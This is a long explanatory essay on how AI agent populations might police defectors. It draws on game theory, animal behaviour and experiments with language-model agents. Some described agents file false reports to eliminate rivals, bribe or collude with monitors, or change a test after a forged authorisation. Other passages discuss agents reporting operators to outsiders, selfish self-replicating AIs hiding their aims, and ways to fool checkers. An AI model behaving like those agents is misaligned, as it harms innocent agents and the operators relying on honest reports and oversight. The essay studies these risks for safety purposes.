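Coordinated punishment is harder to start than to maintain. When punishers are rare, most are alone in their group, so they bear the cost of signaling and get nothing back. They could not spread from rarity among unrelated individuals. At a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups, they could spread only if cooperation produced four times its cost and the quorum was no larger than four. When cooperation produced twice its cost, they could not spread even at this relatedness.

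Sending the signal also has to use substantial resources, or "liars" can signal to start the punishment and then leave the work to others. This is an obstacle for AI agents because they can announce their willingness to report a defector using almost no resources. They might have to commit part of their computing budget before the others believed them.

### Paying for the police in advance

Sigmund and colleagues compared individual punishment with a fund that members pay into before they know whether anyone will free-ride. In their model, five players can each contribute one unit, which triples in value and goes in equal shares to the other four. They can also pay 0.7 into the fund, and each such payment adds 0.7 to every free rider's fine. A player can instead stay out of the game and earn one unit.

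Here is what the fifth player earns when the other four contribute and pay into the fund:

| The fifth player's choice | If the fund fines only defectors | If it also fines those who do not pay into it |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute and pay into the fund | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contribute but do not pay into the fund | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Do neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stay out | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The fund deters defectors whether or not it also fines second-order free riders, who don't pay into it, but it deters those free riders only if it fines them. In long simulations where players copied whoever did best, nearly all players came to support the fund when it fined those who did not pay, compared with only about a seventh when it didn't.

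Individual punishers did well under either rule, but cooperation among them repeatedly broke down and had to start again. The fund is more stable because members can see who has paid even when nobody has defected, whereas with individual punishment, a willing punisher looks the same as a free rider until there is somebody to punish.

Each player in a fully cooperative group earns 1.3 with the fund and would earn 2 without it, so maintaining this stability uses up 35% of the gains from cooperation even if the fund never fines anyone. The model also leaves out punishment of cooperators, which people inflict in some experiments.

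The fund also depends on players being free to stay out. Once everybody defects, they all earn nothing, so players do better by staying out, and cooperation can begin again when few are left. If the game is compulsory, everyone ends up free riding. An operator could avoid the problem of starting a fund by requiring every agent to contribute, say, 2% of its computing budget to monitoring. It would be easy to check that the agents had contributed, but harder to check that the monitors were doing their job.

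### Why inspectors stop inspecting

An agent that monitors others has little reason to continue when there are no defectors to catch. Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game, in which one group decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to inspect. Suppose a defector gains g but loses p if an inspector catches it, while an inspector gives up k to inspect and gains b if it catches a defector. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the share of defectors is above k/b, and defecting is worthwhile only if the share of inspectors who inspect is below g/p.

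In one example, inspecting costs 1, catching a defector earns a reward of 4, defecting gains 4, and being caught carries a penalty of 10. When fewer than 25% of agents defect, inspectors lose by inspecting and start to give it up. Once fewer than 40% of inspectors inspect, defecting becomes profitable and spreads. When more than 25% of agents defect, inspecting becomes worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats.

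Over a full cycle, defection averages 25% whatever the penalty, because the inspectors' costs and rewards alone determine how much defection makes inspecting worthwhile. Raising the penalty from 10 to 40 reduces only the average share of inspectors who inspect, from 40% to 10%.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, studied groups small enough for chance to matter. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copied more successful members of their own group. At the start, half the citizens broke the law and half the inspectors inspected. The cycles eventually ended when one of the two behaviours in each group died out by chance, leaving nobody to copy it from.

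The size of the penalty now made a difference, and moderate penalties worked least well. Very heavy penalties nearly always eliminated crime. Offenders who had been caught almost always reformed, while the inspectors had so little at stake by comparison that they hardly changed their behavior, so crime fell close to zero and then disappeared by chance. Penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime also worked. The cycle came close to a state in which every inspector inspected, and once chance had removed the last one who did not, crime died out.

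When inspectors were extremely scarce, the penalty again made no difference and the outcome depended on the initial crime rate. If that rate was below k/b, the inspectors quickly stopped inspecting and crime spread to the whole population. If it was above k/b, they all inspected and crime disappeared. A group that starts with few offenders can therefore end up with more crime than one that starts with many.

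These outcomes are permanent only because no agent in the simulations tries a behaviour that has died out. If everyone inspects and nobody defects, an inspector that stopped would save the cost of inspecting, and the others would copy it. AI agents that keep producing new defectors through leakage would probably keep cycling, particularly if their monitors can also become lax.

The operator of a group of agents faces the same temptation, because the monitoring budget looks like waste after months without a breach. Nature (2010), in a news article on models of this kind, suggests that long cooperation may similarly erode a society's belief that costly policing is necessary. To avoid this, the operator could reward monitors for careful inspection rather than for catches, or plant fake breaches. With the numbers above, inspecting would remain worthwhile if at least a quarter of the agents a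 monitor checked showed a real or planted breach.

### When most of the accused are innocent

Monitoring also harms cooperators when it flags them by mistake. Suppose 1% of 10,000 agents are defectors, and a monitor flags 95% of defectors and 5% of cooperators. It flags 95 of the 100 defectors and 495 of the 9,900 cooperators, so 84% of the agents it flags are cooperators.

| Defectors in the population | Defectors flagged | Cooperators flagged | Share of flagged agents that are innocent |
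|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 98% |

The monitor is equally accurate in all three rows, but a larger share of its accusations are false when defectors are rarer. Policing that reduces the number of defectors therefore weakens the case for acting on any one accusation.

False positives limit how severe a sanction can be. With 1% defectors, an operator that switched off every flagged agent would lose 495 cooperators to stop 95 defectors. That is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a defector is more than 5.2 times the harm of losing a cooperator. It might be if the defectors were stealing credentials, but is unlikely to be if they were using a little too much processing time. Pausing flagged agents for a second check does much less harm per mistake.

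If the second check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of those in the first, about 90 defectors and 25 cooperators fail both, so cooperators make up about 22% of the agents flagged twice, down from 84% after the first check. But a copy of the first monitor could easily repeat its mistakes. If it repeated all of them, the share would still be 84%, and the operator would be more confident that the flagged agents were defectors. Similarity between models makes monitors agree on a rule, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that an agent broke it.

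False alarms also make heavy penalties harder to justify. Suppose a monitor checks every agent once a day, flags 95% of defectors and 5% of cooperators, and fines those it flags. Defecting then raises an agent's expected daily fine by 90% of the full fine. If defecting gains four units a day, the fine must be above about 4.4 units to deter it, and at that level each cooperator loses an average of 0.22 units a day. With a fine of 40, each cooperator would lose an average of two units a day, half of what it could gain by defecting. The inspectors in Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations never accused an innocent citizen, so the very heavy penalties there fell only on the guilty.

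In the illustrative model, the same error rates would harm the cooperators more than they would weaken containment. If agents switched off whatever they flagged, still at a strength of 0.5 against defectors, the highest leakage the population could withstand would fall only from 4.5% to 4.0% a day. But with leakage at 1%, a population of a thousand would switch off about 24 cooperators a day to stop 19 defectors. An operator could tolerate this if agents were easy to replace and lost little work when they stopped, but it would be very wasteful if they were partway through long tasks.

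### Police who break the rule themselves

The monitors discussed so far have been cooperators, but defectors can police others too. The article in Nature mentions punishers who ignore their own misdemeanours, and others who sincerely condemn some kinds of cheating while practising different ones. An agent of the second type might make unauthorised copies of itself but report every neighbour that used too much processing time.

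Whom agents police matters more for containment than whether they keep the rule themselves, so corrupt police do not always weaken it. In the illustrative model without leakage, the tipping point is 60% defectors because defectors don't police. If they policed other defectors as hard as cooperators do, policing would stay at its full strength of 0.5 however many defectors there were. That exceeds their growth advantage of 0.2, so they would hold one another down and there would be no tipping point. If they instead policed cooperators at the same strength, for example through false accusations, the tipping point would fall to 30%.

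Defectors can also try to bribe inspectors. In the inspection game above, a caught defector would pay up to 10 to avoid the penalty, while the inspector earns only 4 for reporting it. Any bribe between 4 and 10 leaves both better off. Raising the penalty makes this worse, because the defector would then pay a larger bribe to avoid it. To rule out bribery, the operator would have to pay inspectors at least as much for each report as the defector stands to lose. AI agents could offer computing time or shared results as bribes, or agree to keep quiet about each other's breaches.

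Tree wasps show why a defector might police. Wenseleers and colleagues watched undisturbed colonies in which workers laid half of the male eggs. The wasps removed 91% of the workers' eggs within a day but left 96% of the queen's eggs unharmed. Some workers both laid eggs and removed those of others. These workers have an obvious reason to police, since each is more closely related to her own sons than to any other males, and every egg she eats may leave room for one of hers.

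A worker that lays her own eggs benefits directly from policing other workers' eggs, so she has less reason to leave the policing to others. But the colony gains little if she just replaces another worker's egg with her own. Among AI agents, those with the most to gain from a rival's removal may also be the most eager to police. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, some agents used enforcement to get ahead. An operator that relied on such agents would have to check whether the agents they reported had broken a rule.

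## Experiments on AI agents that enforce norms on one another

Ye and Steinhardt tested what happens when any agent can report any other and some of the reporting agents break the rules themselves. They built three simulated settings. In one, agents advertise products on a social network and compete for users' votes. In another, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and a panel of simulated users picks the better answer. In the last, agents fish a shared lake, where the fish population collapses if they take too much. Each setting had written norms, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries.

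In each of 15 rounds, an agent could report another by naming it and giving a reason. Reports were free, and under the simplest rule, one report removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run.

Half the agents in each population were good and half were bad. Some of the bad agents had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. Others had instructions that ranged from winning at all costs to using reports as weapons. A separate model later checked every agent's output to identify who had actually broken a norm, and its verdicts matched those of a more expensive judge about 81% to 89% of the time.

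### Reports as weapons

In the advertising and chatbot settings, the bad agents with extra training filed many false reports, although nobody had taught them to. Good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents, but no good ones, wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor.

The same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports in the fishing setting. A fisher gains most from removing the neighbours that overfish, while an advertiser gains when any competitor disappears, whether or not that competitor broke a rule. But when bad agents had instructions to win aggressively, they filed so many false reports that most of the fishers were gone within three rounds.

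In the illustrative model, false accusations against cooperators lowered the tipping point from 60% defectors to 30%. These experiments cannot show where a tipping point lies, because the share of bad agents was always 50%. Ye and Steinhardt varied only the number of agents, and the rate of false reports in the advertising and chatbot settings was about the same with 16, 32 or 64 agents.

### Holding reporters to account

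One remedy is to check a report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt had a very small language model examine the accused agent's recent actions, and removed that agent only if the model found a clear violation. In a harsher version, they also removed any agent whose report failed the check.

Their other remedy gives each agent a reputation:

reputation = (2 + v)/(3 + v + p)

where v is the number of its reports that passed the check and p is a penalty for those that failed. A new agent starts at 2/3. The system checks an accused agent only when the reputations of those who reported it add up to at least 2/3, so a new agent can trigger a check alone, while an agent with a worse record needs others to agree with it.

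In the simple version, each false report adds 1 to the penalty. An agent can exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones. It could file 100 false reports out of 300 and still trigger a check alone. In the escalating version, the first false report adds 3 to the penalty, the second 6 and the third 9. The same agent could then file only nine false reports out of 300 and still trigger a check alone.

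The table shows how well each rule picked out violators. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

| Rule | Advertising, extra training | Chatbots, extra training | Advertising, told to abuse reports | Chatbots, told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.36 |
| Check first and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 3.00 | 6.83 |
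| Simple reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 1.63 | 1.62 |
| Escalating reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 1.94 | 1.83 |

Removing false reporters works very well against agents that file false reports constantly. Against subtler bad agents it can do worse than chance, because it also removes good agents that make an honest mistake. The escalating reputation came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent, so it is safer for an operator who doesn't know what kind of defector to expect.

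All of these remedies depend on a checker that is not one of the competing agents. The agents make the accusations, but the checker decides which ones count, so the agents only partly police themselves. A capable defector might also learn to fool the checker, but the experiments did not test this.

### Paying to punish free riders

These agents lost nothing by reporting honestly, so they had little reason to leave the reporting to others. Public-goods games do give players a reason to leave the contributing to others. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. The group earns most if everybody contributes, but each player earns more by keeping its own tokens.

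In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group got another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on each other. Each token spent either added one token to another member's earnings or took away three.

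Agents running on Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as people in an earlier experiment with a similar design (18.3), and nearly always chose the sanctioning group. But for every reward they gave, people punished 1.66 times and the Llama agents only 0.06 times. GPT-4o agents contributed 13.7 tokens and practically never punished. All the models preferred rewards, which saved the group tokens because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four.

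Models trained to reason at length before answering did worse. Agents running on o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and gave five or fewer in 69% of cases. Some wrote that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, so the gap may not hold for newer ones.

The experiment does not show whether sanctions caused the cooperation, because agents chose whether to join the sanctioning group. Later studies compared the same game with and without punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, in groups of four. The option to punish raises people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the agents' last-round contributions at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens.

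The agents often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment. Some people also punish high contributors, usually in retaliation, but Teo found almost no link between an agent being punished in one round and punishing others in the next. The largest model mainly punished low contributors, but this did not raise contributions either.

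Bin Tareaf tested a wider range of models under the same rules. The option to punish significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in the worst case by about half of what an agent had available to contribute. Contributions fell further among models that spent more on punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change. However, four models already contributed nearly everything without punishment, so the option could hardly have raised their contributions.

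Punishment can work in such a game. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a case in which agents punished at first and the group then kept its contributions higher without further punishment, as expected if punishment deters defection. But this is one example, chosen to illustrate a success. Teo and Bin Tareaf tested fairly small models with downloadable weights, and the strongest current models may choose their targets better. Still, the results show that an operator cannot assume that agents with the power to punish will use it on defectors.

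### Enforcement that nobody asked for

Agents in these games could see a punishment option in every round, but in practice agents might first have to think of policing one another. In early trials of the chatbot setting, Ye and Steinhardt found that agents concentrated on writing a good answer and rarely considered reporting, even when an opponent's answer was clearly harmful. They had to add a reminder to every round.

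In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let six agents write their own rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose amendments, and all six voted on them. Across 30 runs in three settings, no agent proposed that members pay to punish one another. They preferred minimum contributions and appeals to fairness. Some adopted a 5% penalty for low contributions, but these rules still relied on agents complying voluntarily.

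For comparison, the researchers used an automated search to find good rules to give the agents. In a public-goods game, the search produced instructions to contribute all ten tokens each round and to spend a token punishing anyone who did not. Groups given these rules scored 0.472 on a measure that combines productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own. The instruction to contribute everything could explain much of this gain, even without punishment.

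The imposed rules also stayed in force after they stopped making sense. When the researchers changed the game so that each contribution destroyed value, agents under the imposed rules kept contributing and scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for agents that wrote their own rules. Boyd and Richerson's warning that punishment can sustain a useless rule applies here too, particularly if an operator never revisits the rule.

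Current leading models sometimes correct each other spontaneously. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave agents software to repair and a test that no correct repair could pass, and told them not to change the test. Some agents also read that another agent had changed the test and got away with it. Others read that another agent had changed it but the change had been reversed as a violation, and others read a forged message saying that a person had authorised the change.

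GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed the test in the 150 runs without the forged permission. With it, they changed the test in three of 52 runs. Sol did so twice and Gemini once, and Gemini restored the test on its next turn. A false claim of authority was therefore more dangerous than a bad example from a peer. Some of the instructions said that an unpunished precedent was not permission, but the models resisted the bad example without that sentence too. News that a peer had been punished made no difference, because the agents already left the test alone without it. Each combination of model and condition had only two to seven runs, so the experiment could easily have missed rarer violations.

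The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often agents reported problems. Agents chose from seven actions, including alerting a human. Under Zhang's instructions, Fable alerted a human in all 53 runs and Sol in 10 of 53. Under different instructions, which told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, Fable did so in 6 of 28 runs and Sol in none of 14. In July 2026, hardly any agent considered alerting a human, but those agents were not presented with that option. Agents may also report an impossible task more readily than they report a colleague.

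Zhang also put agents in teams of three with shared files and a message board. Across 42 teams, agents posted 22 messages telling the others what not to do, though nobody had asked them to enforce the rule. Fifteen of these came from the 21 teams that combined Sol, Fable and Gemini, and seven from the 21 teams made up only of Sol. The July incident offered no such comparison between mixed and uniform groups. But Fable regularly posted such warnings, and no team was made up only of Fable, so the difference may come from that one model rather than the mixture. The agents also usually checked a teammate's claim before acting on it, but they had no formal way to fine or remove a teammate.

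In larger groups, cheating and enforcement can emerge together. Zhang cites *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026), in which exploitative strategies spread through the agents' shared infrastructure and other agents independently began to blow the whistle and enforce norms. Policing can therefore arise without an operator designing it. Whether it contains the defectors depends on which behaviour spreads faster, and the emergence of both does not show which one does.

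### Why honest agents are not enough

In *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) tested whether an operator can improve a population just by adding agents that always keep the rule. They simulated 900 agents without using language models. Each agent is a deceiver, a truth-teller or an investigator, and tends to copy neighbours that do better.

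With the settings used for the main results, a deceiver gains 0.1 from meeting a truth-teller, an investigator gains 0.15 from meeting a deceiver, and a truth-teller gains 0.25 from meeting an investigator. The other party loses the same amount in each case. Each strategy therefore beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the population cycles among them. Truth-tellers beat investigators because both are honest but checking lowers only the investigator's payoff, which is a form of second-order free riding.

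Song and colleagues then fixed some agents permanently as truth-tellers or investigators. For each type of network, the table gives the number of fixed agents that had the largest effect and the resulting share among the agents that could still change. For the network with a few hubs, it gives the peak that appeared with very few fixed agents.

| Network | Fixed truth-tellers | Resulting deceivers | Fixed investigators | Resulting truth-tellers |
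|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with four neighbours each | 13% | 85% | 29% | 66% |
| Everyone connected to everyone | 30% | 70% | 20% | 80% |
| A few highly connected hubs | 2% | 89% | 1% | 74% |

Fixed truth-tellers increased deception because they gave deceivers a permanent supply of victims. Fixed investigators increased truth-telling, probably because they beat deceivers and because truth-tellers could benefit from their checking without doing it themselves. Adding fixed agents beyond the peak weakened both effects.

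The exact percentages depend on the assumed payoffs, and the investigators in the simulation never make a mistake. For a real system, the percentages matter less than whether agents police others as well as keep the rule themselves. Agents that keep the rule but never challenge anyone may make defection more profitable, so an operator who adds well-behaved agents should not expect them to contain defectors unless they also police.

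### How the experiments differ

| Study | What prompted enforcement | What it cost the enforcer | How defectors could adapt | Signs of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Steinhardt | An option to report, with reminders for chatbots | Nothing for a true report; possible removal or lost reputation for a false one | By filing false reports | Instructions presented the roles as real |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | An option in every round | One token, from a separate budget | By changing group or contribution | Instructions named the game |
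| Teo; Bin Tareaf | An option in every round | One token for every three removed | By changing contribution | A well-known type of experiment |
| Niranjani and colleagues | An option to punish, but no suggested rules | One token for every three removed | By changing contribution | Instructions described a game |
| Zhang | Nothing, for warnings to teammates | Nothing | There were no planted defectors | An obviously contradictory task |
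| Song and colleagues | Built into the investigators | 0.25 when the partner is a truth-teller | By copying successful neighbours | Does not apply |

None of the language-model experiments in the table let defectors copy themselves, so none tested whether defectors can be removed faster than they multiply, which decides containment in the illustrative model. The warnings in Zhang's teams, the only enforcement that arose without an obvious prompt, took no resources from the agents that gave them. Agents might warn each other less often if each warning used up part of their computing budget.

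As with the naming game, models playing public-goods games may be reproducing experiments from their training data instead of responding to the payoffs. Bin Tareaf checked for this in a related game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally, both get nothing after a rejection. When a rejection instead gave the second player 40 points, that player did better by refusing any lower offer, but only one of 12 models used 40 as its cutoff. An agent that ignores such a change might also ignore a fine, in which case policing would have to block or remove defectors instead of deterring them.

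### Should agents report wrongdoing at all?

An agent that can report defectors to its operator could also report its operator or its user to someone else. A test called WhistleBench measures how readily language models do this. It counts their attempts to send information, without the user's instruction, to recipients such as a compliance team, a government agency or the media.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle, within strict rules. Companies know far more about their products than users do, and an agent inside the product could help correct the imbalance. For example, websites have been found to collect data from visitors who refused consent. An agent could notice this, alert the company and go to an auditor or regulator if nothing changed.

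There are serious objections to letting agents report wrongdoing, and Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge many of them. An agent in a home hears things that its owner has a right to keep private. It might be reasonable for the agent to report a planned terrorist attack, but the case for reporting a teenager smoking marijuana is much weaker. A reporting channel also gives attackers a new way to extract secrets. Companies have little reason to pay for a feature that may expose them, and the law does not yet settle who is liable when an agent wrongly discloses something.

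False accusations are probably the strongest objection. When wrongdoing is rare, even a fairly accurate monitor mostly accuses the innocent, so an agent that sent its suspicions straight to the police or the press could do a lot of harm.

Slavkovik and colleagues propose separating the report from the decision. Their system accepts disclosures about the company only through authorised channels, and checks whether the agent had legitimate access to the information and whether the evidence contradicts the claim. Reports normally go to the company's compliance staff first, but urgent ones can go directly to an auditor or regulator. Only designated investigators can see the reporter's identity. The system resembles Ye and Steinhardt's checked reports and shares their weakness of depending entirely on the checker.

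Slavkovik and colleagues consider reports about other agents perhaps the hardest to justify, because it is unclear how much one agent learns about another's behaviour. This concern applies less to agents that share files and a message board, as those in July 2026 did. If two agents have the same operator, one can also report the other's use of stolen credentials to that operator without breaking a confidence. Most of the objections concern disclosure to outsiders, so an operator could allow internal reports about other agents and still forbid its agents to contact the authorities or the press.

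## The advantage a defector gains over cooperators

The defector advantage is how much faster defectors grow than cooperators when there is no policing. It matters most when defectors can use their gains to make more copies of themselves. In the illustrative model, doubling the advantage cut the leakage that policing could withstand to a ninth of its previous level.

### What sharing costs

Suppose a cooperator gives a fraction s of its earnings to people and spends the rest on running more copies of itself, while a defector spends everything on copies. If both earn the same, the cooperator adds 1 − s copies for each one the defector adds. If each generation entirely replaces the last, the ratio of defectors to cooperators grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s) per generation. If cooperators give away half, the ratio doubles every generation, and defectors that start as 1% of the population become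 the majority after seven generations. If cooperators give away a tenth, defectors take 44 generations to become the majority.

Cooperating AI agents have less left for growth because they spend resources on safety checks and turn down harmful but profitable work. A defector that does neither can grow faster, and if it can pay for processors, it needs only a copy of its weight file to reproduce. A honeybee worker that lays eggs, by contrast, still needs other bees to rear her sons, which limits how far she can use her advantage. However, AI agents often earn their resources by being useful to people, and one that kept everything for itself might soon have no customers. The size of the advantage therefore depends a good deal on who decides which agents multiply.

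### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AIs

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution will probably make the most influential AI agents selfish. Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it spreads its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. Natural selection acts on any population whose members differ, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates. AI agents can meet all three conditions because they differ in goals and abilities, developers base new versions on old ones, and people copy some designs more than others.

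Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has all the options of the first, plus some illegal ones. It may rarely use the illegal options, but it does better whenever breaking the law unnoticed would help, and other companies then copy its design. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken oversight too, because a company that has gone months without having to correct its agent will be tempted to drop the checks. Some developers may build unselfish AIs, but others will build less scrupulous AIs that outcompete the unselfish ones.

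The example works only if the rival's agent often gets away with it. If someone nearly always catches the agent and the penalty exceeds the gain, the extra options are worth nothing. Hendrycks's argument therefore partly assumes that enforcement is weak.

### The reply that people breed AIs

Dogs meet the same three conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, since people still decide which systems to build, release and copy. They do not claim that this makes AI safe, because the result depends on what the breeders want. People also breed fighting dogs, and an army might want aggressive AI.

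Competition between companies need not change this. Airlines compete for passengers, and flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights and regulators insist on them. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But they point out that breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. Boudry gives the same answer in *What Does AI Want?* to Müller and colleagues, who objected that people will be able to judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour.

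A breeder can select only for visible traits, and an AI that understood the selection process might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so selection would not explain how it became so. They also know of no compelling reason to expect selfishness to increase slightly with each generation without designers noticing and selecting against it. The first answer matters little for containment, because a defector can spread whatever made it defect. The second depends on how well designers can detect small changes.

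Developers also control only part of what agents inherit. Agents can learn from one another without anyone's approval, as they did on the message board in July 2026. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, reports a recommendation that human control over the reproduction of AI systems be "absolute and complete". Rana and Singh want regulators to assess whether the whole system around a model can evolve, not just the model.

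Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could evolve in the way he fears if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and expects people would need docile AIs to hunt down any that had gone feral. Whether docile AIs could do that depends on how they fare against selfish ones once people stop breeding either kind.

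### A farming game without human control

Hendrycks made the argument without a formal model. The economist Tyler Cowen asked for one, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). Chassang's *Interactive Alignment* (2026) provides a model in which people choose the agents' first principles and have no control afterward.

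Half of the agents grow barley and half grow hops. In each round, every barley farmer meets a random hops farmer. If they agree to trade, both get beer, and otherwise neither does. Each farmer then sends a fraction s of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die, and farmers win the vacant places in proportion to what they invested. A new farm follows the same rules as the farmer that won its place.

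Beer sent to humans does not benefit the agents, so a group in which everyone cooperates has less to invest than one in which nobody does. This makes the game harder for cooperators than most models of punishment, in which cooperation makes the group richer.

### Why simple rules unravel

An altruist shares a fraction s of its beer with humans and trades with anyone. A selfish farmer among altruists finds as many trading partners as they do, but it invests all its beer while they invest only 1 − s of theirs, so its descendants take over.

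A first-order enforcer also shares, but trades only with farmers that share. A selfish farmer among such enforcers finds no partners and dies out. But when every farmer shares, enforcers have nobody to refuse, so altruists do just as well as enforcers and can become more common by chance. If a few selfish farmers then turn up, altruists gain by trading with them.

Let A be the altruists' share of the population. A rare selfish farmer can trade only when it meets an altruist, so it invests A on average, while farmers that share invest 1 − s. Selfishness spreads once A exceeds 1 − s. If s is 0.5, that happens when more than half of the farmers are altruists, which have stopped enforcing.

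A second-order enforcer refuses to trade with anyone who does not enforce the first rule, but nobody enforces this second rule. Chassang proves that adding any finite number of such rules doesn't help, because a farmer can always drop the highest one without penalty. The same problem arises when group members leave punishment to others. A population of selfish farmers, by contrast, is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few newcomers of any other type cannot invade it. A newcomer that shares invests less than its neighbours, and one that refuses selfish partners has nobody to trade with.

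### How many invaders norm enforcers can withstand

Chassang's solution is a rule that also requires its own enforcement. A norm enforcer shares, and it refuses to trade with any farmer whose rules are weaker than its own in any respect, including the rule about whom to trade with. Norm enforcers resemble Boyd and Richerson's moralists, except that they shun offenders instead of punishing them.

Suppose that a fraction u of the farmers are selfish and the rest are norm enforcers. Norm enforcers trade only with one another, so each finds a partner with probability 1 − u and then invests 1 − s. Selfish farmers can trade only among themselves, which they do with probability u, and they invest everything. They grow faster than the enforcers if

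u > (1 − s)(1 − u)

Collecting the terms in u gives

u > (1 − s)/(2 − s)

When s is 0.5, the threshold is one third of farmers being selfish. If 20% are selfish, they invest 0.2 on average while the enforcers invest 0.4, so selfishness dies out. If 40% are selfish, they invest 0.4 while the enforcers invest 0.3, so selfishness takes over. This threshold changes with s, so its match with the one-third limit for traitorous generals is a coincidence.

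| Share of beer given to humans | Growth of defectors relative to cooperators without policing | Share of selfish farmers above which they take over |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 47% |
| 25% | 1.3 times | 43% |
| 50% | 2 times | 33% |
| 75% | 4 times | 20% |
| 90% | 10 times | 9% |

The more the enforcers give to humans, the smaller the share of selfish farmers needed to overwhelm them. That share stays below half even if the enforcers give very little, because an enforcer that turns away a selfish farmer goes without beer too. When 20% of the farmers are selfish, 32% of all meetings end without a trade.

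### Why repeated mutation favours selfishness

Norm enforcers can repel one small invasion, but farmers may keep changing type. Chassang models this with a fixed number of farms, N. At each step, one farm dies and a new one replaces it. Mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions. Once in a while, selfish farmers win enough places by luck to pass the threshold. Norm enforcers can take over a selfish population in the same way, but they need to reach a larger share of it. With s at 0.5, they need two thirds of the population, compared with one third for selfish farmers.

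The probability that the descendants of one selfish mutant take over a population of norm enforcers is

1/(2 − s)ᴺ⁻¹

The probability that norm enforcers take over a selfish population is (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹ times the probability of a selfish takeover of norm enforcers. With ten farms and s at 0.5, the probabilities are 0.005% and 2.6%, so a selfish takeover is 512 times as likely. In the long run, the population consists of norm enforcers about 0.2% of the time.

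However, the long-run outcome may take a very long time to arrive. With 100 farms, a single selfish mutant has about one chance in 270 quadrillion of taking over, so if mutants arrived one at a time, norm enforcers would last longer than any operator would care about. They are mainly at risk when mutations are frequent, or when many agents change at once because they run on the same model. Assuming equal mutation rates is probably also too optimistic, as Chassang acknowledges, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

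### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Norm enforcers fare worst when they are few, because they go on sharing and refusing trades while most farmers do neither. Chassang's pragmatic enforcers avoid this by adjusting to how common they are. One set of thresholds in the paper works as follows:

| Pragmatic enforcers' share of the population | Whom they trade with | What they give to humans |
|---|---|---|
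| Below 50% | Everyone | Nothing |
| 50% to 85% | Only one another | Nothing |
| 85% to 95% | Only one another | An amount that rises from nothing to half |
| Above 95% | Only one another | Half |

With these thresholds, pragmatic enforcers never grow more slowly than selfish farmers. The two types do equally well when enforcers make up less than 50% of the population. At 60%, enforcers invest 0.6 on average and selfish farmers invest 0.4. At 96%, enforcers give away half their beer and still invest 0.48, compared with 0.04 for selfish farmers.

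Chassang proves that if mutations are rare, a population of pragmatic and selfish farmers spends at least half its time with everyone pragmatic. This requires that the pragmatic farmers don't exclude others until they are half the population, and don't start sharing too early. If they will eventually give away half, they have to wait to share until they are at least two thirds of the population. The bound is cautious, since with ten farms and the thresholds in the table, the same formulas give about 99%, compared with 0.2% for norm enforcers.

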